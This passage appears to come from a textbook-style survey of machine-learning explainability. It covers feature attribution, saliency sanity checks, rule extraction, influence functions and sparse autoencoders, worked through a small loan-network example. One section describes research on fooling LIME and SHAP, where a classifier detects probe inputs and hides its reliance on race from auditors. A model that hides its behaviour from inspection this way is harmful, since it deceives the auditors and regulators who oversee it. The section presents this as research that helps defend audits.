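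By this count, the loan tree scores 5, while the nearest-neighbour model and the network with two hidden neurons each score 6. The scores are a reasonable guide to the arithmetic, but they do not reflect the algebra needed to find the network's limit on debt. The count also includes a tree's unused branches, so a full tree in which each applicant answers 20 questions scores about 2.1 million.

The two approaches can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders. For 30 separate corridors, the museum network has 90 connections with non-zero weights, and the equivalent tree has more than a billion leaves. The network does far better on decision complexity, but the 2020 classification puts trees in the easier class for finding the smallest change.

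## Scoring the inputs: feature attribution

Exact explanations can take too long to compute for a large network, so developers often use a rougher kind called *feature attribution*, which scores each input by how much it contributed to a particular answer. For an image, people usually display the scores as a *saliency map*, a picture in which the important pixels stand out.

Each attribution method uses a different meaning of "contributed". The loan network with two hidden neurons is small enough that we can compare the methods by hand. It gives Q (income 40, debt 24) a score of −0.4, where a positive score predicts repayment.

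### Changes near the input

The simplest method uses the *gradient*, the rate at which the score changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay the same. Only h₁ is active for Q, so the score near Q is 0.1 × income − 0.1 × debt − 2. The gradient is therefore +0.1 for income and −0.1 for debt.

Gradients can be zero for inputs that matter. If an applicant has an income of 30 and a debt of 22, neither hidden neuron is active, so small changes to either input leave the score at −1 and both gradients are zero. But the network would accept the same applicant with an income of 45.

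LIME, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, covers a wider neighbourhood. It works for any model, because it only needs to run the model and record the answers:

1. Make many altered copies of the input, for example by deleting random words from a text or greying out random patches of an image.
2. Run the model on each copy.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are closest to the original.
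4. Fit a linear model with only a few inputs to the results, and use its weights as the scores.

The linear model is a *surrogate model*, a simpler model trained to imitate a complex one, although here it imitates the network only near one input. If f(z) is the network's output for copy z and g(z) is the linear model's, LIME chooses g to minimise

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

The weight π(z) = exp(−d²/σ²) falls as the distance d from the original grows, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.

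The width can change the explanation. Suppose LIME used only four copies of Q, each with either income or debt moved up or down by 5. The fitted weights would be +0.1 for income and −0.1 for debt, the same as the gradient. If the inputs moved by 20 instead, debt's weight would stay at −0.1, but income's would fall to +0.03 because h₂ becomes active at an income of 60 and cancels further gains, while h₁ is inactive at an income of 20.

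Ribeiro and his co-authors showed that LIME can expose a bad model. Their classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts, but LIME gave high scores to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. They also noted that if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", greying out patches cannot reveal the reason, because the tone is not in any one patch.

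### Differences from a baseline

To avoid the problem of zero gradients, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed *integrated gradients*. The user first chooses a baseline, an input that represents the absence of information, such as a black image. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies each average by the distance that input has moved. For input i, with real value xᵢ and baseline value bᵢ, the score is

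IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

The baseline here has no income and no debt, and the network's score for it is −1. On the way from the baseline to Q, both neurons stay inactive until income reaches 25 and debt reaches 15, which is 62.5% of the distance. For the remaining 37.5%, the gradient is +0.1 for income and −0.1 for debt. Income's attribution is 40 × 0.1 × 0.375 = +1.5, and debt's is 24 × (−0.1) × 0.375 = −0.9. They add up to 0.6, exactly the difference between Q's score and the baseline's. This property is called *completeness*. For a real network, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough to approximate the average gradient.

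*Shapley values* are also complete. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its members. The members join one at a time, and each is credited with the change in earnings when they join. A member's share is the average of these credits over all possible joining orders. In a model, the inputs are the members, and an input that has not yet joined keeps its baseline value.

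| Order | Start | After one input | After both | Credit to income | Credit to debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | −1 | 2 | −0.4 | +3.0 | −2.4 |
| Debt, then income | −1 | −1 | −0.4 | +0.6 | 0 |
| Average | | | | +1.8 | −1.2 |

With n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of the other inputs, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S have their real values.

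The two methods divide the same 0.6 differently because Shapley values also take into account an applicant with Q's income and no debt, who is not on the straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues give a simpler case, a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, here 1 and 3, with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the input of 1, while Shapley values split it equally. The researchers thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result.

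*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. It showed that these are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores add up to the model's output, absent inputs get zero, and an input's score never falls if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much in every combination. Twenty inputs have more than a million combinations, so Kernel SHAP tries only a sample of them and estimates the scores with a weighted linear fit, much as LIME does.

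### The comparison behind the scores

SHAP usually replaces absent inputs with values from many background cases instead of a single baseline. The choice of background can change the scores completely, as the Shapley values for Q show.

| Compared with | Score of the comparison | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No income and no debt | −1 | +1.80 | −1.20 |
| Borrower A | 2 | −0.80 | −1.60 |
| The three repaid loans (average) | 1.67 | −0.70 | −1.37 |
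| The three defaulted loans (average) | −1.83 | +0.77 | +0.67 |
| All six loans (average) | −0.08 | +0.03 | −0.35 |

Every row is correct. Q's income of 40 helps compared with having no income, and hurts compared with A's income of 50. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, therefore treat Shapley values as answers to questions of the form "why this output and not that one?" With A as the baseline, the values explain why Q did worse than A. If the baseline is an empty application, they explain why Q did better than an applicant with no income or debt, which few refused applicants would ask.

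*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) recommends choosing the background to suit the question. A refused applicant might want to be compared with people the bank accepted. The average of all past cases is a convenient default, but *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that there may be no possible case with the average output. None of the six loans, for example, has the average score of −0.08.

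Developers must also decide how to fill in absent inputs when the inputs are related. Merrick and Taly imagine a moving company whose applicants are 50% men who lift well, 40% men who do not, and 10% women who do not. Its model recommends every man and no women, regardless of lifting ability. The original definition of SHAP fills in absent inputs from applicants who share the known ones. Every good lifter here is a man, so knowing that someone lifts well also reveals his sex, and a man who lifts well gets equal scores of 0.05 for sex and lifting. Kernel SHAP ignores such links when it fills in absent inputs, and gives him 0.10 for sex and zero for lifting. An auditor who saw only the equal scores would think that the model relied on lifting as much as sex, when it uses only sex.

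*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) treats these as right answers to different questions, some about the model alone and others about the wider system that produces its inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi were more critical in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2019). People often justify SHAP by citing the proof that Shapley values are unique, but the proof applies only after someone has decided what an absent input means. Different decisions give very different scores, so Sundararajan and Najmi called the uniqueness result meaningless in practice.

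### Saliency maps of randomised networks

In the 2010s, researchers often judged saliency maps by whether they looked sensible. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether the maps depended on what the network had learned. In one test they replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and drew a new map at each step. In another they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. That network could only guess on new images. A map that explains what a network has learned should change a great deal in both tests.

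Maps of plain gradients changed when the weights were randomised, as did those of GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map even when all the weights were random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without learning from data.

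With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several rounds of randomisation, and the ranking of pixels by the absolute size of their scores changed little. But the pattern of positive and negative scores stopped resembling the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the input image remains visible in the scores.

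A method that fails these tests cannot explain what a network learned, but passing them does not guarantee correct scores. The tests remain in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the random-weights test to a new image network, and the network's maps changed, as they should, when its weights were randomized.

### Hiding a biased model

LIME and Kernel SHAP run the model on invented inputs, some very unlike real ones. Even Q's Shapley values depend on an applicant with no income and a debt of 24. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed how a dishonest company could exploit this. They trained a detector to tell real records from altered copies. Their model used only race to decide on records the detector classed as real, and an irrelevant feature for the rest. An auditor who ran LIME on this model would mostly be examining decisions that didn't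 use race.

They tried it on the COMPAS records of 6,172 defendants, crime data from 1,994 US communities, and the records of 1,000 German loan applicants. In the German data, the hidden criterion was sex.

| Dataset | LIME misled | SHAP misled | Same predictions as the openly biased model (SHAP attack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

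"Misled" here means the attack moved the top score from the hidden criterion to a harmless feature. For one defendant, LIME's weight for race went from −0.42 to 0. The models built to mislead LIME made exactly the same predictions on real records as the openly biased ones. The attack on SHAP was less effective. It changed some predictions on real records, and on the COMPAS data it worked in only 67% of cases when the model used two irrelevant features.

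These experiments show that a regulator cannot clear a company's model from LIME and SHAP scores alone, although they do not show that the two methods would misrepresent a model that nobody had designed to deceive them. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the attack.

### When methods disagree

Honest users also have to choose between methods that can disagree. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports the experience of 25 data scientists who used these tools at work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One recalled that a past bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

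The researchers then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for several defendants. For news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered (rank correlation 0.90), but integrated gradients and a smoothed version of the plain gradient showed almost no agreement across pixels (correlation 0.001).

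Some of this disagreement is to be expected. On the COMPAS data, the plain gradient agreed with its smoothed version, and integrated gradients agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the first pair disagreed with the second. The loan network shows how this can happen even when neither method has made an error. The gradient for Q's income is +0.1, because a higher income would raise the score. With A as the baseline, integrated gradients give Q's income −1.0, because Q earns less than A. Someone who took both numbers as "the importance of income" would think they contradict each other.

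Many practitioners have no way to resolve disagreements between attribution methods. In 86% of the responses to an online study by Krishna and colleagues, participants either followed an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the network so that different methods agree. Users would then not have to choose between them, but methods that share a flaw can agree on a wrong answer.

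### What the scores cannot reveal

People often want an attribution to tell them what would happen if an input changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for a large group of methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, the scores can be no better than random guessing for this purpose. The theorem has these assumptions:

- The method is complete, so its scores add up to the difference from the baseline.
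- The method is *linear*. If a model just adds up separate functions of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function.
- The input can vary continuously near its present value, and the baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood.
- The models under consideration are flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple bent lines further away. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

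Two models with income as their only input show why the theorem holds. Both give a score of −1 at an income of 0 and a score of 1 at an income of 40. The first model's score rises steadily and keeps rising past 40, while the second's climbs to 2 at an income of 30 and then falls. For an applicant who earns 40, with a baseline of zero income, completeness requires every such method to attribute +2 to income in both models. But a raise would increase the applicant's score in the first model and lower it in the second. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs.

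Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such a pair exists for any two behaviours a user wants to tell apart. Any rule for reading the scores then satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the rule's worst-case chance of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity is its worst-case chance of correctly reporting that the behaviour is absent. A coin toss has 0.5 for each, so it reaches the limit.

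The theorem rules out two common inferences, that a positive score means raising the input would raise the output, and that a score of zero means the input has no effect. One study of clinical trials had taken Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria made no difference to patients' survival. The same inference would be wrong for Q. When Q is compared with all six loans, Q's income has a Shapley value of only +0.03, because the positive and negative comparisons nearly cancel out. Yet the network would accept the application if Q earned 45 instead of 40.

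A worst-case theorem doesn't rule out that ordinary training might produce better-behaved networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used each method's attribution scores to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. They then checked these predictions by varying the input by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME were sometimes much better on tables, but every method was close to random guessing on images.

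### Asking a narrower question

The theorem does not apply to linear models, and the plain gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. For other questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task exactly and then testing the model directly. If Q wants to know whether a higher income would help, the bank can run the network again with an income of 45. Testing takes many more runs when many inputs can change together. In one example, finding out with over 90% sensitivity whether a model reacts to a ten-pixel watermark would take about 20,000 runs, even assuming a limit on how fast the model's output can change.

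Defenders of attribution can reply that completeness was meant for a different task. Sundararajan and colleagues considered it desirable when the size of the output matters, such as when a model sets an insurance premium. A customer who pays €100 more than a neighbour may reasonably ask how much of the difference comes from age and how much from the car. Shapley values with the neighbour as the baseline divide up the €100, but they don't predict what the customer would pay with a different car.

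Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the field in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that every method relies on assumptions. They want researchers to report the choices behind their scores, such as the baseline, the meaning of an absent input and the size of the neighbourhood. They also warn that what is true of the model may not be true of the world. For example, a higher income could raise Q's score without making Q any more likely to repay.

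Users can also check a particular explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested measuring how well LIME's linear model matches the real model on the altered copies, and showing users the result. A poor match would mean that the network's output is too nonlinear near that input for a few weights to describe.

### Attribution in language models

Recent work applies these methods to language models, where the inputs are the words of a prompt. A common test removes the words with the highest scores and measures how much the answer changes. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) found a flaw in one family of such tests. These tests keep more of a word's information when its score is higher, so a method that gives every word a high score keeps more of the prompt, which makes the comparison unfair. The paper proposes a correction that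 makes every method keep the same expected amount of information.

The effect of removing an input can also be hard to detect in a language model. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tested methods for identifying the input sentences that led to a model's output, and noted that a model can often write plausible text from memory without them. A version of LIME did well on one measure because the sentences it chose shared words with the output, but shared words are weak evidence that those sentences caused the output.

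Attribution is also harder for long answers, because the prompt affects later words partly through the words the model has already written. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces these indirect effects instead of scoring the prompt separately for each word. In tests with two 8-billion-parameter models and two datasets, this method beat direct scoring in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. The gain shows that direct scoring misses some of the prompt's influence, but it doesn't measure how much the new method still misses.

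*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. The scores must predict the effect of changing the inputs, and the changes must be of a kind that appeared in the model's training. Gradients fail the first condition because the slope at one point does not predict the effect of deleting a word. Removal methods fail the second because they feed the model unfamiliar text. The paper proposes training the model on prompts with parts missing.

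*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested predictions of this kind on 116 features that a sparse autoencoder had found inside a model. The researchers scored the features with SHAP and other methods, then changed each feature and recorded the effect. SHAP's scores had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effect, but predicted its direction no better than chance. In the linear version of the experiment, the weights of a linear classifier predicted the direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

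## Explaining a network with rules or examples drawn from it

Attribution gives Q one score for income and another for debt. A decision tree would give Q a condition, and a nearest-neighbour model would show Q the files of past borrowers. Researchers have tried to get both kinds of reason from networks, by extracting rules from a trained network and by finding the training cases that influenced its answers.

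### A tree that imitates the network

The simplest way to extract rules is to train a decision tree on the network's answers instead of the real outcomes. The tree is a surrogate model, like the linear model in LIME, but it approximates the whole network and not just its behaviour near one input. Its *fidelity* is the share of test cases on which it gives the same answer as the network, whereas a model's accuracy is the share on which it gives the right answer.

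The loan network with two hidden neurons classified all six past loans correctly, so a tree grown on those classifications is the same loan tree as before, which predicts repayment if income is above 37.5 and debt is at most 32.5. The tree's fidelity on the six loans is 100%. Yet it accepts Q, whom the network refuses, so the bank cannot use it to explain the refusal. If applicants were spread evenly over incomes from 20 to 60 and debts from 0 to 50, the tree would agree with the network on only 82.5% of them.

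Six loans are too few to reveal the difference, but the bank can run the network on as many invented applicants as it likes. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, used this idea in the mid-1990s for a program called TREPAN:

1. Label the training cases with the network's answers.
2. Choose the leaf of the tree with the most to gain from another question. Its priority is the share of cases that reach it, multiplied by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree.
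3. Invent cases that satisfy every condition on the path to that leaf, and run the network on them. TREPAN considers at least 1,000 cases before it chooses a question.
4. Add the question that best separates the network's answers. It may have the form "are at least two of these three conditions true?"
5. Stop when every leaf almost certainly contains a single answer, or when the tree reaches a size limit.

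Among the evenly spread applicants, 37% reach the loan tree's accepting leaf, and the tree mispredicts the network's answer for 27% of those. That gives the leaf a priority of 0.10, the highest in the tree, so TREPAN would next search for a question that separates applicants like Q from the rest.

Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 questions and compared them with ordinary trees grown on the real outcomes.

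| Task | Network accuracy | Ordinary tree accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than the ordinary trees on every task. They were also smaller, averaging 10 questions on the protein-coding DNA task, compared with 155 for the ordinary trees. They are less impressive as explanations, because on the promoter task the tree contradicted the network about one time in seven. A user could not have learned this from the tree's good accuracy alone.

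Average fidelity also doesn't show where a surrogate fails. *ReasonX* (2026) therefore reports fidelity separately for each leaf. For the leaf that Q reaches it would be 73%, so the bank would at least know that the path may not be the network's reason. A surrogate can also match a network closely yet lose some of what made it useful. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a linear surrogate closely matched a network that predicted medical insurance costs, but it predicted the real costs less accurately than the network did. Deeper networks are also harder to imitate. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) found that the fidelity of ordinary trees, used as local surrogates, levelled off or fell once networks had more than two or three layers.

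### Rules from the hidden neurons

Unlike TREPAN, which ignores the inside of the network, the program in Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen's *DeepRED* works backwards through the layers. It first grows a tree that predicts the network's answer from the outputs of the last hidden layer. For each condition in that tree, such as "h₁ is above 1.75", it grows another tree that predicts the condition from the layer before, and it continues until it reaches the inputs. It then substitutes the trees' rules into one another and deletes the contradictory ones.

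This does not help with Q. In the loan network, the condition "h₁ is above 1.75" alone separates the accepted loans from the refused ones, and the tree that predicts this condition from income and debt is the same loan tree. With only six cases, DeepRED produces the same error as before.

DeepRED did much better on a network that detects whether an odd number of its eight inputs are 1. An ordinary tree grown on this network's answers did no better than guessing on new cases, because knowing any single input doesn't help predict the answer. DeepRED also used the intermediate results in the hidden layers, and from 150 of the 256 possible inputs it recovered rules that matched the network perfectly. But it produced 128 rules with eight conditions each, although a person can describe the function in one sentence. Across the five networks that Zilke and colleagues tried, about 46% of the runs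 exceeded a limit of 24 hours or 10 gigabytes of memory.

DeepRED's rules are still approximate. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) extracts rules that always agree with the network. The method requires every input to have a fixed set of categories, such as "red" or "yellow". A neuron like those in the loan network outputs either zero or a weighted sum, so the program can list the combinations of categories that determine which. It works layer by layer until it has the combinations that determine the network's answer. In the paper's example, a network that judges tomatoes by colour and size reduces to two rules: a tomato is ripe if it is red and medium, or red and big.

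The lists of rules were much longer for real data, even though the networks had only nine hidden neurons. Lal and Mithal also tried keeping only the rules that applied to at least one training case.

| Dataset | Rules in the full list | Rules in the short list | Fidelity of the short list | Its fidelity on the network's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
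| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admission | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Car quality | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

For nurseries and cars, the short lists reproduced only about half of the network's errors, which are the answers a developer would most want explained.

### Would a perfect explanation replace the network?

Cynthia Rudin argues that a surrogate must misrepresent the network somewhere unless its fidelity is perfect, in which case people could use the surrogate instead of the network. The loan tree's answer for Q is an example of such a misrepresentation.

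An exact translation of a network into rules is not necessarily readable. A lender could replace the income network with the full list of 12,802 rules that NN2Rules extracted from it and get identical decisions. But the rules would be no easier to understand than the network, which consists of fewer than 300 numbers. The list is long partly because NN2Rules considers the inputs in a fixed order, which splits single rules into several.

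The argument also does not apply to explanations of a single answer. Every rule in the full list is true of the network, so a rule that covers someone's case can serve as a faithful reason for the answer they received, even though that rule alone could not replace the network.

Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, translate a network exactly into a tree whose questions use weighted sums. For the loan network, the questions would be whether income exceeds debt by more than 10 and whether the two add up to more than 70. Each leaf contains a formula for the score. The formula in Q's leaf is 0.1 × income − 0.1 × debt − 2, which a reader could also find by hand. Monke and colleagues build only the branches that training cases reach, which makes their method much faster than an earlier one of the same kind. They estimate that translating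 a network with 10,000 hidden neurons would take 3 to 30 minutes, though it might need hundreds of gigabytes of memory.

They acknowledge that such trees may be too complex to understand, so they summarise them as attribution scores. Q's income would get 40 × 0.1 = +4.0 and Q's debt −2.4. They call these scores the ground truth. The remaining part of Q's score is −2, but the network gives an applicant with no income and no debt a score of −1, because the formula in Q's leaf doesn't apply to that applicant. Even with an exact formula, someone still has to decide what to compare Q with.

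Rules based on sampled cases, like TREPAN's, come with no guarantee. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proved that checking whether a rule holds for every input of a network is coNP-complete, as is checking a sufficient reason. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) suggests running an optimal search, like CORELS's, on the network's answers. This would find the best surrogate of a given size, but that surrogate could still be wrong about Q.

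### Training networks that trees can imitate

Another option is to change the network. An ordinary tree tests one input at a time, so it can only approximate a condition like "income exceeds debt by more than 20" with a staircase of separate thresholds. Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, discourage such conditions during training by minimising

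error + λ₁ Σ |W| + λ₂ Σ |WᵀW − I|

Here W is the table of weights in a layer, I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute values of all entries. The first penalty pushes weights towards zero, so that each neuron uses few inputs. The second is high when neurons in the same layer weight their inputs similarly, so it pushes them towards different inputs.

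The penalties raised the fidelity of the extracted tree from 81% to 92% on records of 100,000 hospital patients with diabetes, and from 89% to 94% on data about *Titanic* passengers. On data about mushrooms, fidelity was 98% with or without them. An earlier method by Wu and colleagues penalises the length of the tree's paths directly. It gave better results on one artificial problem but took roughly 30 to 70 times as long, because it has to train a second network to estimate those lengths.

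The reasons were unstable even when fidelity was high. Schaaf and colleagues trained ten networks on the diabetes data from different random starting weights. With one setting of the penalties, the trees had an average fidelity of 98%, but all ten gave the same answer for only 59% of test patients. Strong penalties could also make a tree too simple. One tree for mushrooms tested only whether the mushroom had no odour. Rudin's argument is strongest here, because if such a small tree can replace the network, the developer could just use the tree.

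### Rules for parts of a language model

Researchers have recently extracted rules for individual components of language models. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, used sparse autoencoders to find features in the outputs of the attention layers of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. They then looked for word patterns that switch each feature on or off. In their illustration, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" makes "English" more likely, but Montreal followed by "speaks" makes it less likely.

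About 100 rules of the first type described most features well, though less well in later layers. More than a quarter of the features also had rules of the second type, which people easily miss when they look only at texts that activate a feature. The test was fairly easy, because the rules only had to separate the strongest activations from cases with no activation. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) takes a similar approach, fitting decision trees to individual neurons in a network trained on the board game Othello.

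### Pairing a network with a nearest-neighbour model

In 2019, Eoin Kenny and Mark Keane proposed pairing a network with a k-NN model that searches the same training data. The network makes the prediction, and the k-NN model supplies similar past cases as the explanation. Deep k-NN instead bases the prediction itself on the neighbours.

To make the cases relevant to the network's reasoning, Kenny and Keane compare them by *contributions*, meaning how much each input or neuron added to the network's score. In the loan network, h₁ contributes its output and h₂ contributes minus its output. Q's contributions are 0.6 and 0. The nearest borrower is F, with 0.5 and 0, followed by D, with 0 and 0. A and C tie for third place, with 3 and 0. F and D both defaulted, so a majority of the three nearest neighbours supports the network's refusal, whereas ordinary k-NN predicted repayment. Contributions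 would also stay the same if training had doubled h₁'s output and halved its weight, whereas the neuron's raw output would change.

F's file may still puzzle Q, because neither F's income of 25 nor F's debt of 10 is close to Q's. The network treats the two as alike because F's income exceeded debt by 15 and Q's exceeds it by 16, but this explanation isn't in the file.

Researchers can test more strictly whether a network works by comparing cases. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) examines networks trained in advance to make predictions from new tables of data. It proposes simple rules for what they compute, such as a vote among labelled rows or a comparison with the average of each class. To pass, a rule must match the network's predictions and keep matching them after researchers disable the parts of the network that the rule leaves out. A rule based on class averages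 passed for three versions of a model called TabICL.

### Which training cases shaped the answer

A training case similar to Q may not have caused Q's result. If the bank removed F and retrained the network, Q's result might stay the same, while removing a borrower who looks nothing like Q might change it. Retraining the network without each training case in turn would show which cases affect the result, but this takes far too much computation for a large network.

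*Influence functions* estimate the result without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trace them to robust statistics in the 1970s and credit Koh and Liang (2017) with adapting them to deep learning. The influence of training case z on the answer for case z′ is

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, and ∇L(z) lists how the loss on z changes with each weight. H, the *Hessian*, describes how the average training loss curves around the trained weights. The product H⁻¹∇L(z), divided by the number of training cases, estimates how the weights would change if z were removed from training. Multiplying this by ∇L(z′) estimates the resulting change in the loss on z′. A positive result means removing z would make the model worse on z′.

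Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, which is the chance of repayment it predicts for everyone. Its loss is ½(θ − y)², where y is 1 for a repaid loan and 0 for a default. Training on the six loans gives a θ of 0.5. For D, who defaulted, the gradient is 0.5, and H is 1. The formula predicts that removing D would raise θ by 0.5 ÷ 6, to 0.583. Retraining on the other five loans gives 0.6, which is close to the estimate.

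Neural networks violate this formula's assumption that the weights sit at the bottom of a bowl-shaped region of the loss. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and the surface may be flat or curve downwards in some directions. The usual corrections make the formula computable but shift its result away from the effect of removing a case. That effect also varies with the randomness of retraining, and measuring it one case at a time can miss the influence of groups. If two borrowers have identical records, removing either one may change little, although removing both would matter. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found influence functions fragile, numerically unstable and inaccurate for larger networks.

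### Influence in large language models

H is also impractically large for big models. It would have a billion billion entries for a model with a billion weights, so researchers replace it with a cruder approximation. The simplest method leaves H out and measures only how similar the gradients of the two cases are.

Sindlinger and colleagues recount discouraging results from earlier studies of influence methods. Grosse and colleagues, who first applied influence functions to large language models in 2023, observed that the scores mostly reflected surface features of the text rather than its meaning. Chang and colleagues (2025) found that an influence method was worse than a standard keyword search at finding training texts that stated a given fact. Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found documents supporting a fact among the 500 most influential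 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

These results could mean that the method failed or that the model learned the fact from texts that do not state it. Sindlinger and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations by controlling the training data. For example, they removed every sentence with a reflexive pronoun such as "himself", trained a second model on the rest, and checked whether it still preferred "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself". They then tested whether influence functions identified the removed sentences as the source of the full model's preference. They did the same for facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland.

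The texts with high scores were relevant on average, but some did not contain the grammatical form or fact in question. The results varied with the task, model size and approximation. The models were small and trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens. Dai and colleagues (2026) have evidence that indirect examples can matter. For 15 grammatical patterns, they removed influential sentences that did not contain the pattern, and accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of random sentences.

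A list of influential texts is a reasonable starting point for finding the source of an answer, but only retraining can confirm the source. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type of method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim about a model's training data.

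## Tracing the computation inside a network

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to recover the steps a network takes from a question to its answer, which extracted rules and lists of influential training texts leave out. Researchers look for features inside the network, work out which features activate which others, and then change some features to see whether the answer changes as predicted.

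### Finding features

Much of this work has used sparse autoencoders, which suit networks that store more features than they have dimensions (the superposition that Cammarata now disputes). A sparse autoencoder takes a layer's activations, x, and turns them into a much longer list of feature strengths, a, most of which are zero. It then rebuilds the activations from a dictionary that contains one direction for each feature:

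a = max(0, Ex + b)

x̂ = Da + c

Training adjusts the numbers in E, D, b and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of features in a that are not zero)

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activations, and λ is the penalty for each active feature. In the earlier example of a model with only two numbers for cats, cars and trees, a picture of a cat and a car gives (0.5, 0.87). The cat and car directions at full strength rebuild this exactly, so the total is 2λ. The cat direction alone gives a total of λ plus a squared error of about 1, so using both features gives a lower total if λ is below 1.

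The penalty can also favour features that are too specific. If the dictionary had room for a fourth direction, "cat with car", that direction alone would rebuild the same two numbers with a penalty of only λ. Researchers call this tendency *feature splitting*, and it seems to get worse as dictionaries grow.

The features come without names. To label one, a researcher or a language model reads the passages that activate it most strongly and writes down what they have in common.

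### From features to a graph

A sparse autoencoder shows which features are present at one point in a network, but not how the network computed them. A *transcoder* has a similar design, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. Its features can then stand in for the layer's neurons.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a version whose features can also write to later layers. If xₗ is the residual stream at layer l and yₗ is the real output of that layer's neurons, then

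aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ)

ŷₗ = Σ D(k, l) aₖ, summed over layers k = 1 to l

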